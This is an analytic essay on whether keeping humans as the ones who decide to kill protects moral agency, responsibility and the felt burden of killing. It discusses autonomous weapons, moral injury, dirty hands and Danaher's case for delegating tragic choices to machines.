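# Human moral agency and the burden of killing as reasons to keep human deciders

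## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Some people hold that humans should keep making decisions to kill or punish because of what handing those decisions to machines does to the people who would otherwise make them. They argue that responsibility lapses, moral judgement weakens without practice, and taking a life stops feeling grave. Philosophers, lawyers and military officers have developed the argument mostly for autonomous weapons, but it also applies to judges, jurors and executioners. It differs from the more familiar objection that machines will kill the wrong people because, if sound, it would apply even to a machine that never did worse than a soldier.

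In a hypothetical strike, an officer watches a video feed of a man whom analysts suspect of being a fighter. He is loading a van outside a workshop, and a family lives next door. She weighs what she can see and approves the strike, and the missile kills the man and two of his neighbours. In a second version, the strike is carried out by an autonomous weapon, which is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A commander activated it that morning and gave it an area and a type of target. It finds the man and fires, and the same three people die. We also assume that the weapon is no more likely than the officer to mistake a bystander for a fighter. The victims fare the same in both versions, so what is lost when the weapon replaces the officer?

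Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics of these weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a person or a machine does the killing. Treating the two as equally accurate is an idealisation. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that a machine could reliably tell a combatant from a civilian, but assumes for the sake of argument that it could, because otherwise the machine's mistakes would settle the matter before anyone considered the question of principle.

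### The decider and the victim

One answer is that a machine wrongs the people it kills, however accurately it aims. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) locate that wrong in the targeting process, where a system that cannot weigh a person's moral worth sorts him into a category and acts on the result. They treat the damage to the people who do the killing as a further harm. Writers often do not separate the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes a single position, that killing requires human moral agency and that delegating it "violates human dignity regardless of outcomes".

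A small change to the case shows how the decider-centred argument differs from one based on the wrong done to the victim. Suppose a fault has cut the officer's console off from the missile, and the weapon happens to fire by itself at the moment she presses the button. She goes home believing that she killed three people. If a machine's killing wrongs the victim, all three have been fully wronged. Yet the officer exercised her judgement and will feel the deaths as her own, so most of what the decider-centred argument is meant to protect remains.

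The argument aims to protect moral agency, the capacity to recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what one does. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI systems, reports that the dominant philosophical accounts reserve this capacity for humans with certain powers, typically adults, and exclude very young children, animals and computers. A machine's "autonomy" refers only to how long it can run without instructions. Leveringhaus adds that soldiers have often held their fire even under orders, whereas an autonomous weapon that has picked its target will carry out its programming. Pity can stop a killing that the laws of war allow, and this difference would not show up in a measure of accuracy.

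How much agency a person keeps depends on their role in operating the weapon. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop watches the weapon work and can intervene only to stop an attack. A commander who activates a weapon and cannot intervene afterwards is out of the loop. These labels describe the weapon's design, and practice can differ. Christof Heyns warned in his 2013 United Nations report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, that a supervisor may have too little time and information to use an override, which leaves the human effectively out of the loop.

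### Three claims about the decider

Philosophers have argued most closely over the responsibility claim. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who should be tried for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the buyers of that risk, and a system that learns will make choices they could not predict or control. The commander ordered the deployment but did not choose the target. A court cannot punish the machine, because it does not suffer. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for the adult in charge to control what happens but not developed enough to answer for it. The result is a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine has caused harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

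Several writers think the responsibility gap is only apparent. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon, and that nothing would have happened if it had not been activated. Leveringhaus points out that a commander who deploys a weapon knowing it is unpredictable imposes a risk on everyone in the area and can be held responsible for that. States can be held responsible too. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales went on a shooting rampage, although he had acted outside the chain of command. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, and sees the danger in people using a machine's output as "moral insulation".

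These replies seem right about blame, since a commander switched on the weapon that struck the workshop. But that commander is responsible for a policy and a level of risk, and never considered the man with the van, whereas the officer looked at him and decided. If the responsibility claim is still defensible, it is as a claim about that difference. Sparrow also saw that giving a human the last word does not remove the problem, because a pilot who fires on a symbol that software has marked as hostile is relying on a judgement someone or something else made.

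The skill claim is that delegating decisions to kill could erode moral skill through lack of practice. Moral skill is the practised ability to see what matters morally in a situation and respond well to it. The officer uses hers when she wonders about the family next door, while a commander who only sets areas and target types uses it less. The philosopher Shannon Vallor writes about moral deskilling. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on emergency technologies, applies the term to systems that consistently take morally sensitive decisions away from people and so erode the skill and confidence they need to make them. Delegating hundreds of strikes might have this effect, though delegating one would hardly matter.

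The burden of killing is the felt weight of having taken a life, including guilt, regret and the sense of having to answer for it. An opinion piece from a Washington think tank, EPPC's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War*, calls that weight what soldiers most need to remain humane. Heyns and the defence analyst Paul Scharre both want a person to carry it. Drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on massacres, Renic and Schwarz argue that people kill more readily when an authority authorises the act, when routine breaks it into small procedural tasks, and when they no longer see the victims as human. They argue that operators who defer to a machine meet all three conditions at once. One of their own examples complicates the case for a human in the loop. People approved the strikes in the American drone programme, yet Barack Obama said that "the machinery of it started becoming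 too easy".

### Two versions of each claim

Each claim comes in a version that depends on later conduct and a version that does not.

| Claim | Agency matters because conduct improves | Agency matters even if conduct never improves |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility lapses | With nobody to blame or prosecute, commanders have less reason to prevent the next wrongful killing | A person ought to own a killing, whether or not owning it prevents another |
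| Moral skill decays | Officers out of practice judge badly when the machine fails or a new kind of case turns up | Sound judgement about life and death is part of a good character, even where a machine would judge as well |
| Killing stops feeling grave | People who feel the weight hold back more next time | Someone who feels nothing after a killing has failed to take in what happened |

Sparrow gives reasons of both sorts for his principle. If nobody can identify the culprits, prosecutions for war crimes fail, with disastrous effects on how armies fight. He also thinks that the least we owe our enemies is that someone accept responsibility for their deaths. This second reason rests on what soldiers owe the people they kill, not on consequences, so it is still partly about the victim. Anyone defending a purely decider-centred version has to explain why the officer is worse off, or a worse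 person, for never having made the decision.

Researchers can test the left-hand versions by comparing people who decide with people who delegate, to see who takes more care, keeps their judgement sharper and kills fewer bystanders. No such comparison could refute the right-hand versions, because they contain no prediction about conduct. They do have factual premises, however. If officers in the loop approve targets in seconds and think no more about them, keeping them there preserves neither the judgement nor the gravity that the argument is meant to protect. The argument would also be weaker if commanders who activate autonomous weapons felt the deaths as keenly as officers in the loop do. How many extra deaths either version could justify is a separate and harder question.

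### Moral injury and PTSD

The clinical literature covers the burden of killing under two related ideas, and researchers do not always measure the one that matters for the argument. One of them, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), is a diagnosis centred on reactions to threat and trauma. In *Moral Injury* (2014), Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans for 20 years, describes PTSD as sensible adaptations to other people trying to kill you, which persist after the danger has passed.

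Moral injury is lasting harm with a different origin. On Shay's definition, it occurs when a person with legitimate authority betrays "what's right" and the stakes are high, and all three elements are necessary. In *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009) define the injurious experience as perpetrating, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about "acts that transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". Shay accepts both forms and distinguishes them by who did the violating, a powerholder or oneself. *Defining Moral Injury* notes that clinicians still have no agreed definition.

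Litz and colleagues also set out how the harm develops. A person becomes aware that an act contradicts their moral code and tries to reconcile the two. Someone who puts the act down to extreme circumstances may manage it. Someone who reads it as proof of a permanent flaw feels shame, withdraws from others, and so misses the contact that might have corrected that belief. Fear need play no part. In the studies they review, exposure to atrocities went with intrusive memories and avoidance but not with the constant state of alarm typical of PTSD. (Shay disagrees about his own form: he has seen betrayal by a leader leave the body as alarmed as a physical attack would.)

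The overlap is large enough to make PTSD scores hard to interpret. Litz and colleagues cite a study in which Vietnam veterans who had killed in light combat reported more PTSD symptoms than those who had been in heavy combat without killing. A PTSD score may therefore partly reflect the effect of killing, but it can also be high from fear alone.

Shay describes a case similar to the strike on the workshop. A Marine sniper at Fallujah saw through his scope an enemy sniper with a baby strapped to his chest. The Marine believed that the rules of engagement allowed the shot and that he owed it to the Marines he was protecting. He fired and saw the round land, and Shay thinks he will probably live with that memory for the rest of his life. His burden could be a fitting response to what he did, and it becomes moral injury only if it does him lasting harm.

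Psychiatrists have recently become more open to that possibility. In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association added moral problems to an existing category for religious and spiritual problems in its diagnostic manual. The Human Flourishing Program (2025), the Harvard group that proposed the change, says it recognises such struggles without treating them as a disorder. Mattson, Peteet and Maguen (2026) advise clinicians that a morally injured patient's distress may come from an accurate moral judgement, which a therapist should not rush to correct. This lends some support to the view that the burden is apt, but it does not show that anyone should arrange for soldiers to carry it.

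### From burden to restraint

Most of the empirical work bears on the left-hand version of the gravity claim, which predicts that a person who decides on a killing will feel its weight and show more restraint afterwards, so that fewer people die wrongly. This prediction is about later strikes, whereas the equal accuracy in the opening case covered only a single afternoon.

The argument links deciding to kill with feeling the burden of it, but either can occur without the other. Leveringhaus doubts that NATO pilots who bombed Serb targets from 15,000 feet in the Kosovo war, without ever seeing them, were thinking mainly about the value of human life. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), a study of soldiers who work alongside autonomous weapons, the US Navy officer Alexander argues that operators may come to feel responsible for what the machine does, much as a blameless driver feels remorse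 after hitting a child. His claim is theoretical and relies on analogies with drone crews and bomb-disposal teams, because nobody had yet studied operators of such weapons.

The claim that feeling leads to restraint is the least secure part of the argument. Litz and colleagues report that guilt, which is about a particular act, is associated with lower rates of risky and illegal behaviour and often leads people to make amends. Shame, which is about the whole self, is associated with withdrawal, anger and less empathy, and they suspect it is more integral to moral injury. Shay goes further and says that moral injury damages character and promotes violence. Among Vietnam veterans, having killed predicted later violent behaviour even after researchers controlled for combat exposure. These are correlations in people who had left the war, so they cannot show how a serving officer would handle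 her next strike, but they are a reason not to assume that soldiers who feel a heavier burden will show more restraint.

Even real restraint saves lives only if officers hold back from the right attacks. An officer who hesitates to attack the workshop may spare the neighbours, or she may let a fighter drive away and kill someone else.

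## Arguments for and against making a person carry the burden of a killing

If hesitation can lead to deaths as well as prevent them, the claim that the officer would act better than a machine is a weak reason for leaving the decision with her. Some writers would still leave it with her, because they think someone should bear the burden of the deaths at the workshop. Some opponents reply that a person will bear that burden whether a human or a machine fires the missile. Others reply that a decent army would spare its people from it.

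### Heyns's argument and Scharre's

Heyns told the United Nations in 2013 that a person must decide whether to use lethal force, and by deciding must "internalize", or assume responsibility for, the cost of each life lost. His argument, with its unstated steps filled in, is as follows.

1. Someone ought to internalise the cost of each life lost in war.
2. A person does this by deliberating and then deciding to use lethal force.
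3. A machine cannot do it, because machines "lack morality and mortality".
4. People who internalise the costs of war hold themselves and their societies to account for them, and so try to prevent the next war.
5. Therefore people, and not machines, should decide to use lethal force.

Heyns gives historical evidence for the claim about preventing war, which supports the opening premise. After two world wars, he writes, the people who had personally made the central military decisions founded the United Nations. When he was writing, nearly 70 years had passed without another global war, which he attributes to the long-term effects of insisting on human responsibility for killing.

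This is weak evidence. The founders of the League of Nations had also lived through a world war, and another followed about twenty years later. Nuclear weapons explain the long period without another world war after 1945 at least as well. The leaders who founded the United Nations had approved whole campaigns, not chosen which houses in Hamburg would burn. If deciding changed them, it was the kind of decision a commander makes when setting an area and a type of target, and commanders would still make those decisions in a war fought with autonomous weapons.

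The premise about deliberation has a similar problem. Heyns accepts that people would stay in a "wider loop", since they would program the weapon's goals and choose when to activate it. Activating a weapon that kills people is one way of deciding to use lethal force. His premise excludes it only if someone must decide about each particular person killed, and his phrase "each life" suggests that he means this. But he also says that delegation removes a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible", which allows that a soldier under fire may never have had one.

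Paul Scharre makes a related argument in *Army of None* (2018), quoted by Alexander, that "someone should bear the moral burden of war". He grants that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons bore the burden of killing, and that this would be better on a purely consequentialist view. But he argues that relying on algorithms as a "moral crutch" weakens people as moral agents, and he asks what sort of people we would be if we handed over the responsibility.

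Scharre's argument concerns the character of a whole society and does not specify who should carry the burden of killing. A defence minister who lost sleep over the war might be enough for him. Heyns requires someone to consider each death individually, which no minister could do for ten thousand deaths. Neither argument explains why the burden should fall on a junior officer, who did not start the war and may be the least able to stop it.

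### Regret, reluctance and dirty hands

The philosopher Bernard Williams's essay *Ethical Consistency* offers a reason why the strike on the workshop should weigh on someone even if it was lawful and right. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires rather than between beliefs. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, explains the difference with examples of his own. A man who believes that he married on a Friday gives up that belief when he looks up the date and finds that it was a Saturday. But someone who wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer fellowship in New York still wants New York after choosing Aruba. Similarly, a doctor who can save only one of two patients still owed something to the other. This is a moral remainder, an obligation or regret that outlasts even a justified choice. Danaher calls a choice tragic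 when a moral remainder is unavoidable.

The two neighbours had a claim not to be killed. Even if something outweighed that claim, on Williams's account they, or their surviving family, are still owed an acknowledgement and perhaps money. That is a good reason for someone to take responsibility for the strike, but it need not be whoever picked the target, since a government can apologise and pay.

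Williams's idea of agent-regret ties the feeling more closely to one person. The blameless driver in Alexander's analogy comes from Williams's essay *Moral Luck*, where he drives a lorry and feels something that a passenger in the same cab would not. His friends will rightly try to talk him out of this feeling, but they would think less of him if they succeeded too easily. A person can therefore feel agent-regret without having done anything wrong, as long as what happened was his own doing.

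Agent-regret probably does not help Heyns's case. It is a fitting response once somebody has killed, but Williams gives no reason to make sure that a person does the killing. If driverless cars killed exactly as many children as human drivers do, hardly anyone would keep human drivers on the road so that someone could regret each death. A defender of Heyns can answer that soldiers kill on purpose, and that a deliberate killing should be some person's act in a way that an accident need not be. That seems right about the man with the van, but less clearly right about the neighbours, whom nobody was trying to kill.

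Williams also made a practical argument in *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), where he wrote about politicians who must sometimes lie, bully or worse. He held that only people who are reluctant to do such things when they are necessary have much chance of not doing them when they are unnecessary. An officer who hates approving strikes will ask whether each one is needed, which an autonomous weapon will not do. Engineers can partly imitate this reluctance by requiring a high level of confidence before the weapon fires. But a commander under pressure can lower that threshold by changing a setting, and would find it harder to overcome an officer's conscience. Williams had in mind the people who give orders, however, so his argument is a reason to want reluctance in whoever sends the weapon out. It applies to the officer only if she can actually refuse.

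Michael Walzer's essay *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973) gives the case philosophers usually discuss. A politician has won office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and his forces have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it anyway. Walzer thinks he was right to give the order and also did wrong by giving it, and that his guilt shows he is a moral man and not merely a politician. Walzer admires the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill for a just cause and then accept execution for it. Politicians face no such punishment, so much of it is left to their own conscience.

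The idea of dirty hands gives weaker support for making a person carry the burden than it first seems to. Walzer's politician has dirty hands because he authorises torture, even though another man carries it out. If guilt passes up through an interrogator to the person who gave the order, there seems to be no reason it would stop at a machine. Joseph Wiinikka-Lydon argues in *Dirty Hands and Moral Injury* (2018, abstracted on PhilArchive) that a veteran's moral injury can itself be part of what dirties the hands of the leader who sent him. On that view, the officer's suffering is something her government has to answer for, which makes it an odd reason to keep her at the console.

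Walzer's argument is also of limited help because, in his account of war, soldiers on both sides lose their immunity from attack, so killing an enemy fighter does not by itself give anyone dirty hands. In the workshop case, the harder question is about the neighbours, and that would be true even if the man had been a general.

### Whether the commander still carries it

Ezio Di Nucci would say that the person who activated the weapon that hit the workshop has lost no responsibility. In *The Control Paradox* (2021), he denies that people can delegate responsibility to machines. Danaher gives a variation on one of Di Nucci's cases, in which a hospital's managers must divide money among treatments for different illnesses. If they decided themselves, they would answer for the result. If they let a machine decide and the allocation goes badly, the manufacturer might also be responsible for a fault,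 but the managers still chose to use the machine. Di Nucci sees no reason why they should answer for any less.

Danaher agrees that the managers are responsible for delegating. He denies that nothing has been lost, and gives three reasons:

- Choosing to delegate is a separate act from making the tragic choice, and can be blameless when the choice itself is not. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may be wise to bring in an arbitrator, and his decision is then sealed off from theirs.
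- People who understand how hard tragic choices are should be slow to blame or shame anyone for delegating one.
- Perhaps nobody ought to have been responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place, so delegation removes nothing that should have been there.

The farmers' case does not carry over well to weapons. The arbitrator is a person who takes on the responsibility the farmers give up, and they can complain to him if he divides the field corruptly. When a commander delegates to a weapon and makes the same argument, no person has taken on his responsibility. The plea for leniency is about how harshly to treat the person who delegates, so Di Nucci could accept it without giving up his view. Only the claim that nobody should answer for a tragic choice contradicts him, and it depends on the strike being tragic in Danaher's sense.

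Di Nucci seems to have the stronger argument on responsibility, at least for a commander who knew what the weapon was likely to do. The law may not support his position as well. Heyns notes that commanders are criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. He leaves open whether commanders will understand an autonomous weapon's programming well enough to be criminally liable for what it does.

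Responsibility is also only half of what Heyns was asking for. The other half is feeling the burden, and a commander can be fully responsible for thirty deaths and feel untroubled by them. Alexander expects commanders to feel it, and compares them to a Marine company commander, who feels answerable for what each Marine does once deployed despite being unable to control it. However, that commander knows the Marines and will hear what they did. Only evidence can show whether people feel the same about a machine's targets. Di Nucci's argument cannot settle this, because it concerns people's obligations rather than their feelings.

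One of Heyns's own proposals might bring the two closer together. He suggests armies could record every lethal engagement and review all the footage afterwards, whoever was killed. If the commander had to sit through that review, someone would at least confront each death, even if no human was in the loop when the weapon fired. The review would come too late for the man with the van, and would bring back much of the distress that other writers want to remove.

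### Danaher's case for delegating

Heyns and Danaher agree that delegating to machines can leave nobody carrying the burden, but Danaher thinks this is sometimes good. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations or values in which every option sacrifices one of them. Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. One argument is that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, so a doctor who could save only one of two patients never had a duty to save both. Another is that a close look at the consequences will show which duty outweighs the other. Danaher, following Williams and the philosopher Lisa Tessman, replies that the abandoned patient is still a loss on either argument, because values such as freedom and well-being cannot be measured on a common scale and one person cannot replace another. He adds that even if all of this is wrong, reasonable people are unsure about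 it, and their uncertainty is enough to leave them troubled by what they chose.

Danaher says people cope in three ways. One is illusionism, in which they convince themselves that there was no conflict. An officer might tell herself that the rules on proportionality settled the matter and that the neighbours are therefore not her concern. This protects her from distress and paralysing doubt, but it is a form of denial and can collapse if she keeps thinking about the conflict.

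Delegation passes the choice to someone else, who may have more expertise or less at stake, but it often passes on the suffering too. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at appalling material so that other users do not have to. A public that employs an officer to approve strikes arguably passes the suffering to her in the same way. People who delegate too readily may also lose the ability to judge for themselves.

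Heyns and Scharre want people to face the choice and accept responsibility for it, which Danaher calls responsibilisation. Danaher agrees that this builds moral agency, but argues that it also leads people to punish others for failing to solve insoluble problems, and that new technology makes this worse. He cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for something the system's designers and owners controlled. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation could easily be blamed in this way.

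Danaher argues that delegating a tragic choice to a machine reduces the burden of delegation, because the machine does not suffer for the choice and no moderator or officer is left distressed by it. This works only if people accept the resulting responsibility gap. If they look for someone to blame afterwards, they bring the burden back. He thinks most of the benefit comes before the decision, when people tell themselves and each other that the choice is not theirs to make.

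Danaher limits the proposal to tragic choices, and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable and that actually engage with the values in conflict. He thinks delegating to machines does less harm but may still cause moral agency to atrophy, so he wants people to keep making enough hard decisions to stay in practice. The argument would fail if the machine could suffer, but he thinks present-day machines cannot.

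Danaher considers the objection that a lottery would do just as well. When three sailors are on a raft that will hold only two, drawing lots is quick and does not rank anyone's life above anyone else's. He accepts lotteries in such cases and points out that machines are good at running them. But many conflicts are less evenly balanced, and then people want a decision that weighs the considerations, perhaps more of them than a human mind can hold.

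A more worrying objection is agency laundering, in which someone hides their part in an outcome by routing the decision through a machine. Danaher's example is Facebook, which blamed the complexity of its advertising system after helping advertisers target antisemites. His boldest reply is that if nobody ought to be responsible for a tragic choice, there is nothing of value to launder. But he accepts that bad actors will call ordinary choices tragic, so he wants an open discussion, before any decision is delegated, of whether the choice really is tragic and whether delegating it is worth the loss of agency. He also wants social insurance funds to compensate people who are harmed unexpectedly. Such a discussion would be hard to arrange for weapons, because armies keep their targeting methods secret and the people most likely to object live in the country under attack.

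Some defenders of algorithms argue that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore, because programmers have to state the trade-off in code. A weapon's designers, for example, would have to specify how many civilian deaths a given target would justify. Danaher answers that engineers can build systems that blend the considerations opaquely, as human minds do, and that opacity is sometimes a merit. Opacity may be tolerable in a hospital budget, but in war, states that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would break international law. They could hardly do that properly for a weapon designed to conceal how it values civilians.

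### Whether targeting decisions are tragic

Danaher's examples are ventilators, hospital budgets and driverless cars. To apply his argument to the workshop, we have to separate two questions that the officer faces. The first is whether the man is a fighter, which is a question of fact. If she gets it wrong, she has made the same kind of mistake as getting the day of the wedding wrong. The second is whether killing him is worth the risk to the family next door. That question does set a military aim against the lives of particular people, and something of value is lost whichever way she answers it.

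Even so, her position differs from that of the doctor with two patients. The doctor will fail one patient whatever she does, but the officer can usually decline to fire, and declining wrongs nobody unless the man is about to hurt someone. The officer is also choosing whether to kill, while the doctor is choosing whom to save. The sailors' lottery provides a rough test. If the considerations on each side were balanced, tossing a coin over the strike would be acceptable, but most people would be appalled by an officer who did so.

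A story Scharre tells in Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, a 2018 talk on his book, shows that a decision can need a person even when it is far from tragic. His Army Ranger sniper team was hiding on a mountain near the Pakistani border when a girl of five or six walked a long loop around them with some goats. They later realised that she had been reporting their position by radio. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards, and the gunfight forced the team to leave. Scharre says that the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot the girl, because she was scouting for the enemy, and that a machine programmed simply to follow the law would have killed her. When the team discussed what to do next time, they talked about searching civilians for radios, and nobody suggested shooting a child.

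The soldiers did not feel torn, so there was no tragic burden for a machine to relieve, and leaving the choice to one would have been disastrous. Shay's sniper, who saw a baby strapped to the man he had to shoot, did face something like a tragic choice, and Danaher's argument fully applies to his case. But few people would trust a machine with that shot, and Danaher himself requires confidence in the system. Autonomous weapons are most plausible where the moral question is simplest. Scharre mentions the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for enemy radars, and ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Decisions to attack such targets seldom trouble anyone, so delegating them saves little distress.

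Danaher could return to his point that a choice need only seem tragic to do damage. If the choice seems tragic to the officer, she will suffer, whatever philosophers conclude about it. Her suffering then becomes the main reason for sparing her the choice.

### Sparing soldiers moral injury

The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* quotes a co-founder of Foundation, a company that makes and sells robot soldiers, as saying there is "a moral imperative" to send them to war in place of people. Erich Riesen, a philosopher, argues more carefully for a similar view in the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). He starts from Bradley Strawser's defence of drones, which rests on the principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle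 to psychological risk, such as depression and PTSD, and to moral risk, the risk of becoming culpable for a wrong. He concludes that a state ought to use an autonomous weapon if it follows the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system does and nothing else would reduce these risks as much.

Riesen thinks that people would still be responsible. He relies on Simpson and Müller, who argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that regulators can set a tolerance level for a weapon, as engineers do for other dangerous products. The regulator is to blame if the level allows too many civilian deaths, the manufacturer if the weapon does not meet the level, and the operator if they use it in conditions it was not built for. Guilt would then move from young soldiers to companies and governments. Riesen agrees with Heyns and Scharre that somebody should feel it, but he says it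 belongs with those institutions.

Riesen also thinks it is better to spread culpability thinly. In his example, three high-level targets are in a house with three civilians, and either one commander or a panel of eleven decides whether to strike. The panel consists of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders, and decides by secret majority vote. The commander and the panel are equally likely to decide correctly, but Riesen prefers the panel. A hundred people who each feel one unit of pain are better off than one person who feels a hundred, because intense pain is disproportionately bad, and he believes culpability works the same way. To illustrate, suppose the badness of a share of culpability is the square of its size. A lone commander with a share of 1 bears a badness of 1, while eleven people with shares of 1/11 bear a total of 11 × (1/11)² = 1/11.

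The sum works only if culpability is divided among the people who share a decision, and there is reason to doubt that it is. When six panel members outvote five and approve a wrongful strike, each of the six may be as blameworthy as the commander would have been alone, in which case there are six guilty people instead of one. Riesen also spreads the burden in this example by adding ten human deciders, so the example supports putting a committee in the loop at least as well as it supports taking the officer out.

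Riesen accepts that diffuse responsibility could make drone pilots careless, but says that it cannot affect an autonomous weapon's behaviour. That is true of the weapon itself, but diffuse responsibility may still make the commander who activates it or the engineers who test it careless, and how often it kills the wrong people depends on their care. Some worry that wars which harm fewer soldiers will be easier to start. Riesen replies that the same complaint applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, and that the size of the effect is an empirical question. He concludes only that states have strong moral reasons to keep developing these weapons and should not ban them now.

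In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2022) examine whether moral injury obliges armies to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons. They treat moral injury as a deterioration of character that just institutions must try to prevent. They ask whether autonomous weapons can reduce it, and do so better than similar measures, and if so, whether using them for this purpose is ethically desirable. Alexander reads them as finding replacement "ethically imperative", but their abstract is more cautious. It says that autonomous weapons could "in principle" relieve soldiers of the onus of killing, but it also weighs the danger of moral injury against that of moral deskilling and refers to "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue. The abstract commits them to a duty to prevent moral injury, but not to a duty to use autonomous weapons to do so.

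Riesen's argument is weakest in its comparison with other measures, because it depends on nothing else working as well. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* (2019) describes a Reaper drone pilot who watched a boy collect the pieces of his dead father and arrange them in the shape of a man. The pilot, who had a son of about the same age, handed over the controls and walked out. The article's title indicates its remedy, which is to prepare people to live with what they do. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of civilian harm caused by teams of humans and AI, likewise assumes that armies should reduce moral injury, which it takes to mean making sure soldiers understand why they are fighting and why their orders are justified. It acknowledges that the assumption is controversial, since an absolute pacifist would expect anyone who kills to be morally injured.

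*Drones Risk and Moral Injury* starts from the same distress as Riesen does and treats it as an additional reason to restrain drone violence. If approving strikes injures the people who approve them, an army could build a machine that approves strikes without being injured, or it could ask whether there are too many strikes and kill fewer people. Building the machine is attractive only to someone who is already confident that most of the strikes should happen.

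Critics also warn that sparing soldiers the burden of killing harms their character. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, argues that soldiers develop military virtues through repetition on the job, and that these virtues would slowly fade if machines did the work. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant give a different reason for leaving people exposed to blame and remorse.

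### What blame and remorse are for

Most accounts of the responsibility gap attribute it to nobody knowing what the machine would do, or nobody being able to control it. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think this misses the point, because people often lack the same knowledge and control when they act without machines. Psychologists have found that hunger, tiredness and unnoticed cues affect what people choose, and that people sincerely give false explanations afterwards. We hold each other responsible anyway, and Vallor and Vierkant think this is justified because it makes people more responsible over time. On this view, responsible agency takes constant upkeep, like being a competent mountain biker, and is not a fixed trait like lactose intolerance.

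People maintain their moral agency through each other's reactions. Someone harms another person, meets their anger, feels shame or remorse and takes more care afterwards. This only works if the person who did the harm is vulnerable to the other's reaction, and machines are not. Vallor and Vierkant's more troubling point is that the humans around a machine often are not either. They compare a doctor who misses a diagnosis, and cannot say why, with a professional who only spot-checks the output of a diagnostic system that makes the same mistake. In both cases the patient is permanently disabled. The doctor may have had no more insight into the error than the spot-checker, but she is more vulnerable because she faces the patient and could lose her reputation, while the spot-checker sees only a sample of results.

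This gives Heyns an account of how carrying the burden could make someone a better decider, which his historical example did not provide. It also counts against Riesen's view. If culpability for a death is divided among a standards body, a contractor's test team and a commander, each share may be too small to change anybody. Riesen sees the small shares as a benefit, but on Vallor and Vierkant's account they stop people from learning. Their argument is less damaging to Danaher, who wants to delegate only tragic choices and would keep others for practice. But people may do most of their learning from tragic choices, since they learn little from easy ones.

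Vallor and Vierkant's argument justifies only some burdens, because it treats blame as worthwhile when it makes people more responsive to others. The shame that Litz and colleagues describe does the reverse, because it makes people withdraw. A defender of human deciders who relies on Vallor and Vierkant therefore has to want armies to treat moral injury and prevent it where they can, and cannot count the officer's moral injury as a reason to keep her in the loop.

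She may also not be vulnerable in the way they require. The doctor's patient can confront the doctor, complain or sue. The family next door to the workshop will probably never learn who approved the strike, and her own side may classify that information. If she feels remorse, it has to come from the video feed and her own conscience, because nobody on the ground can tell her what she got wrong. Keeping her in the loop means someone could answer to the survivors, but she never has to unless the army investigates the strike and lets them be heard.

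## Moral deskilling: whether judgement is lost when machines decide

Before her paper with Vierkant, Vallor gave another reason for keeping soldiers in practice. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she argued that soldiers who no longer decide when to use force will lose the ability to decide well. On this argument, the damage comes from lack of practice, so it would occur even if nobody confronted soldiers about the people they had killed.

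### From practice to virtue

Her argument runs as follows.

1. An army needs soldiers with military virtues such as courage, honour and compassion, because these separate its violence from that of criminals and mercenaries.
2. Nobody can have such a virtue without the moral skill that goes with it.
3. People acquire moral skill only by repeatedly making the kind of decision it concerns.
4. Autonomous weapons, and software that chooses targets, take over those decisions.
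5. Soldiers therefore stop acquiring the skill, and military virtue loses its basis.

Vallor explains the link between practice and skill with the example of honesty. A beginner copies someone who is honest. With enough practice she can see for herself when to tell the truth, whom to tell and how much to say. Skill alone does not make her virtuous, since she might know what honesty requires and lie anyway. But without the skill she will get things wrong however good her intentions are. Vallor takes this from Aristotle, who thought that people acquire virtues, like skills, by habit.

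She does not think war itself can be virtuous, but she values virtue in soldiers because it keeps them in the same moral community as civilians and even the enemy. It restrains them from harming civilians and helps them live with what they have done. Where armies stop trying to cultivate it, as in Rwanda and at Srebrenica, she expects distrust and fear to last for generations. She also contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the hostility towards veterans of Vietnam, whose country no longer saw their service as virtuous. The politics of the two wars would explain that contrast at least as well.

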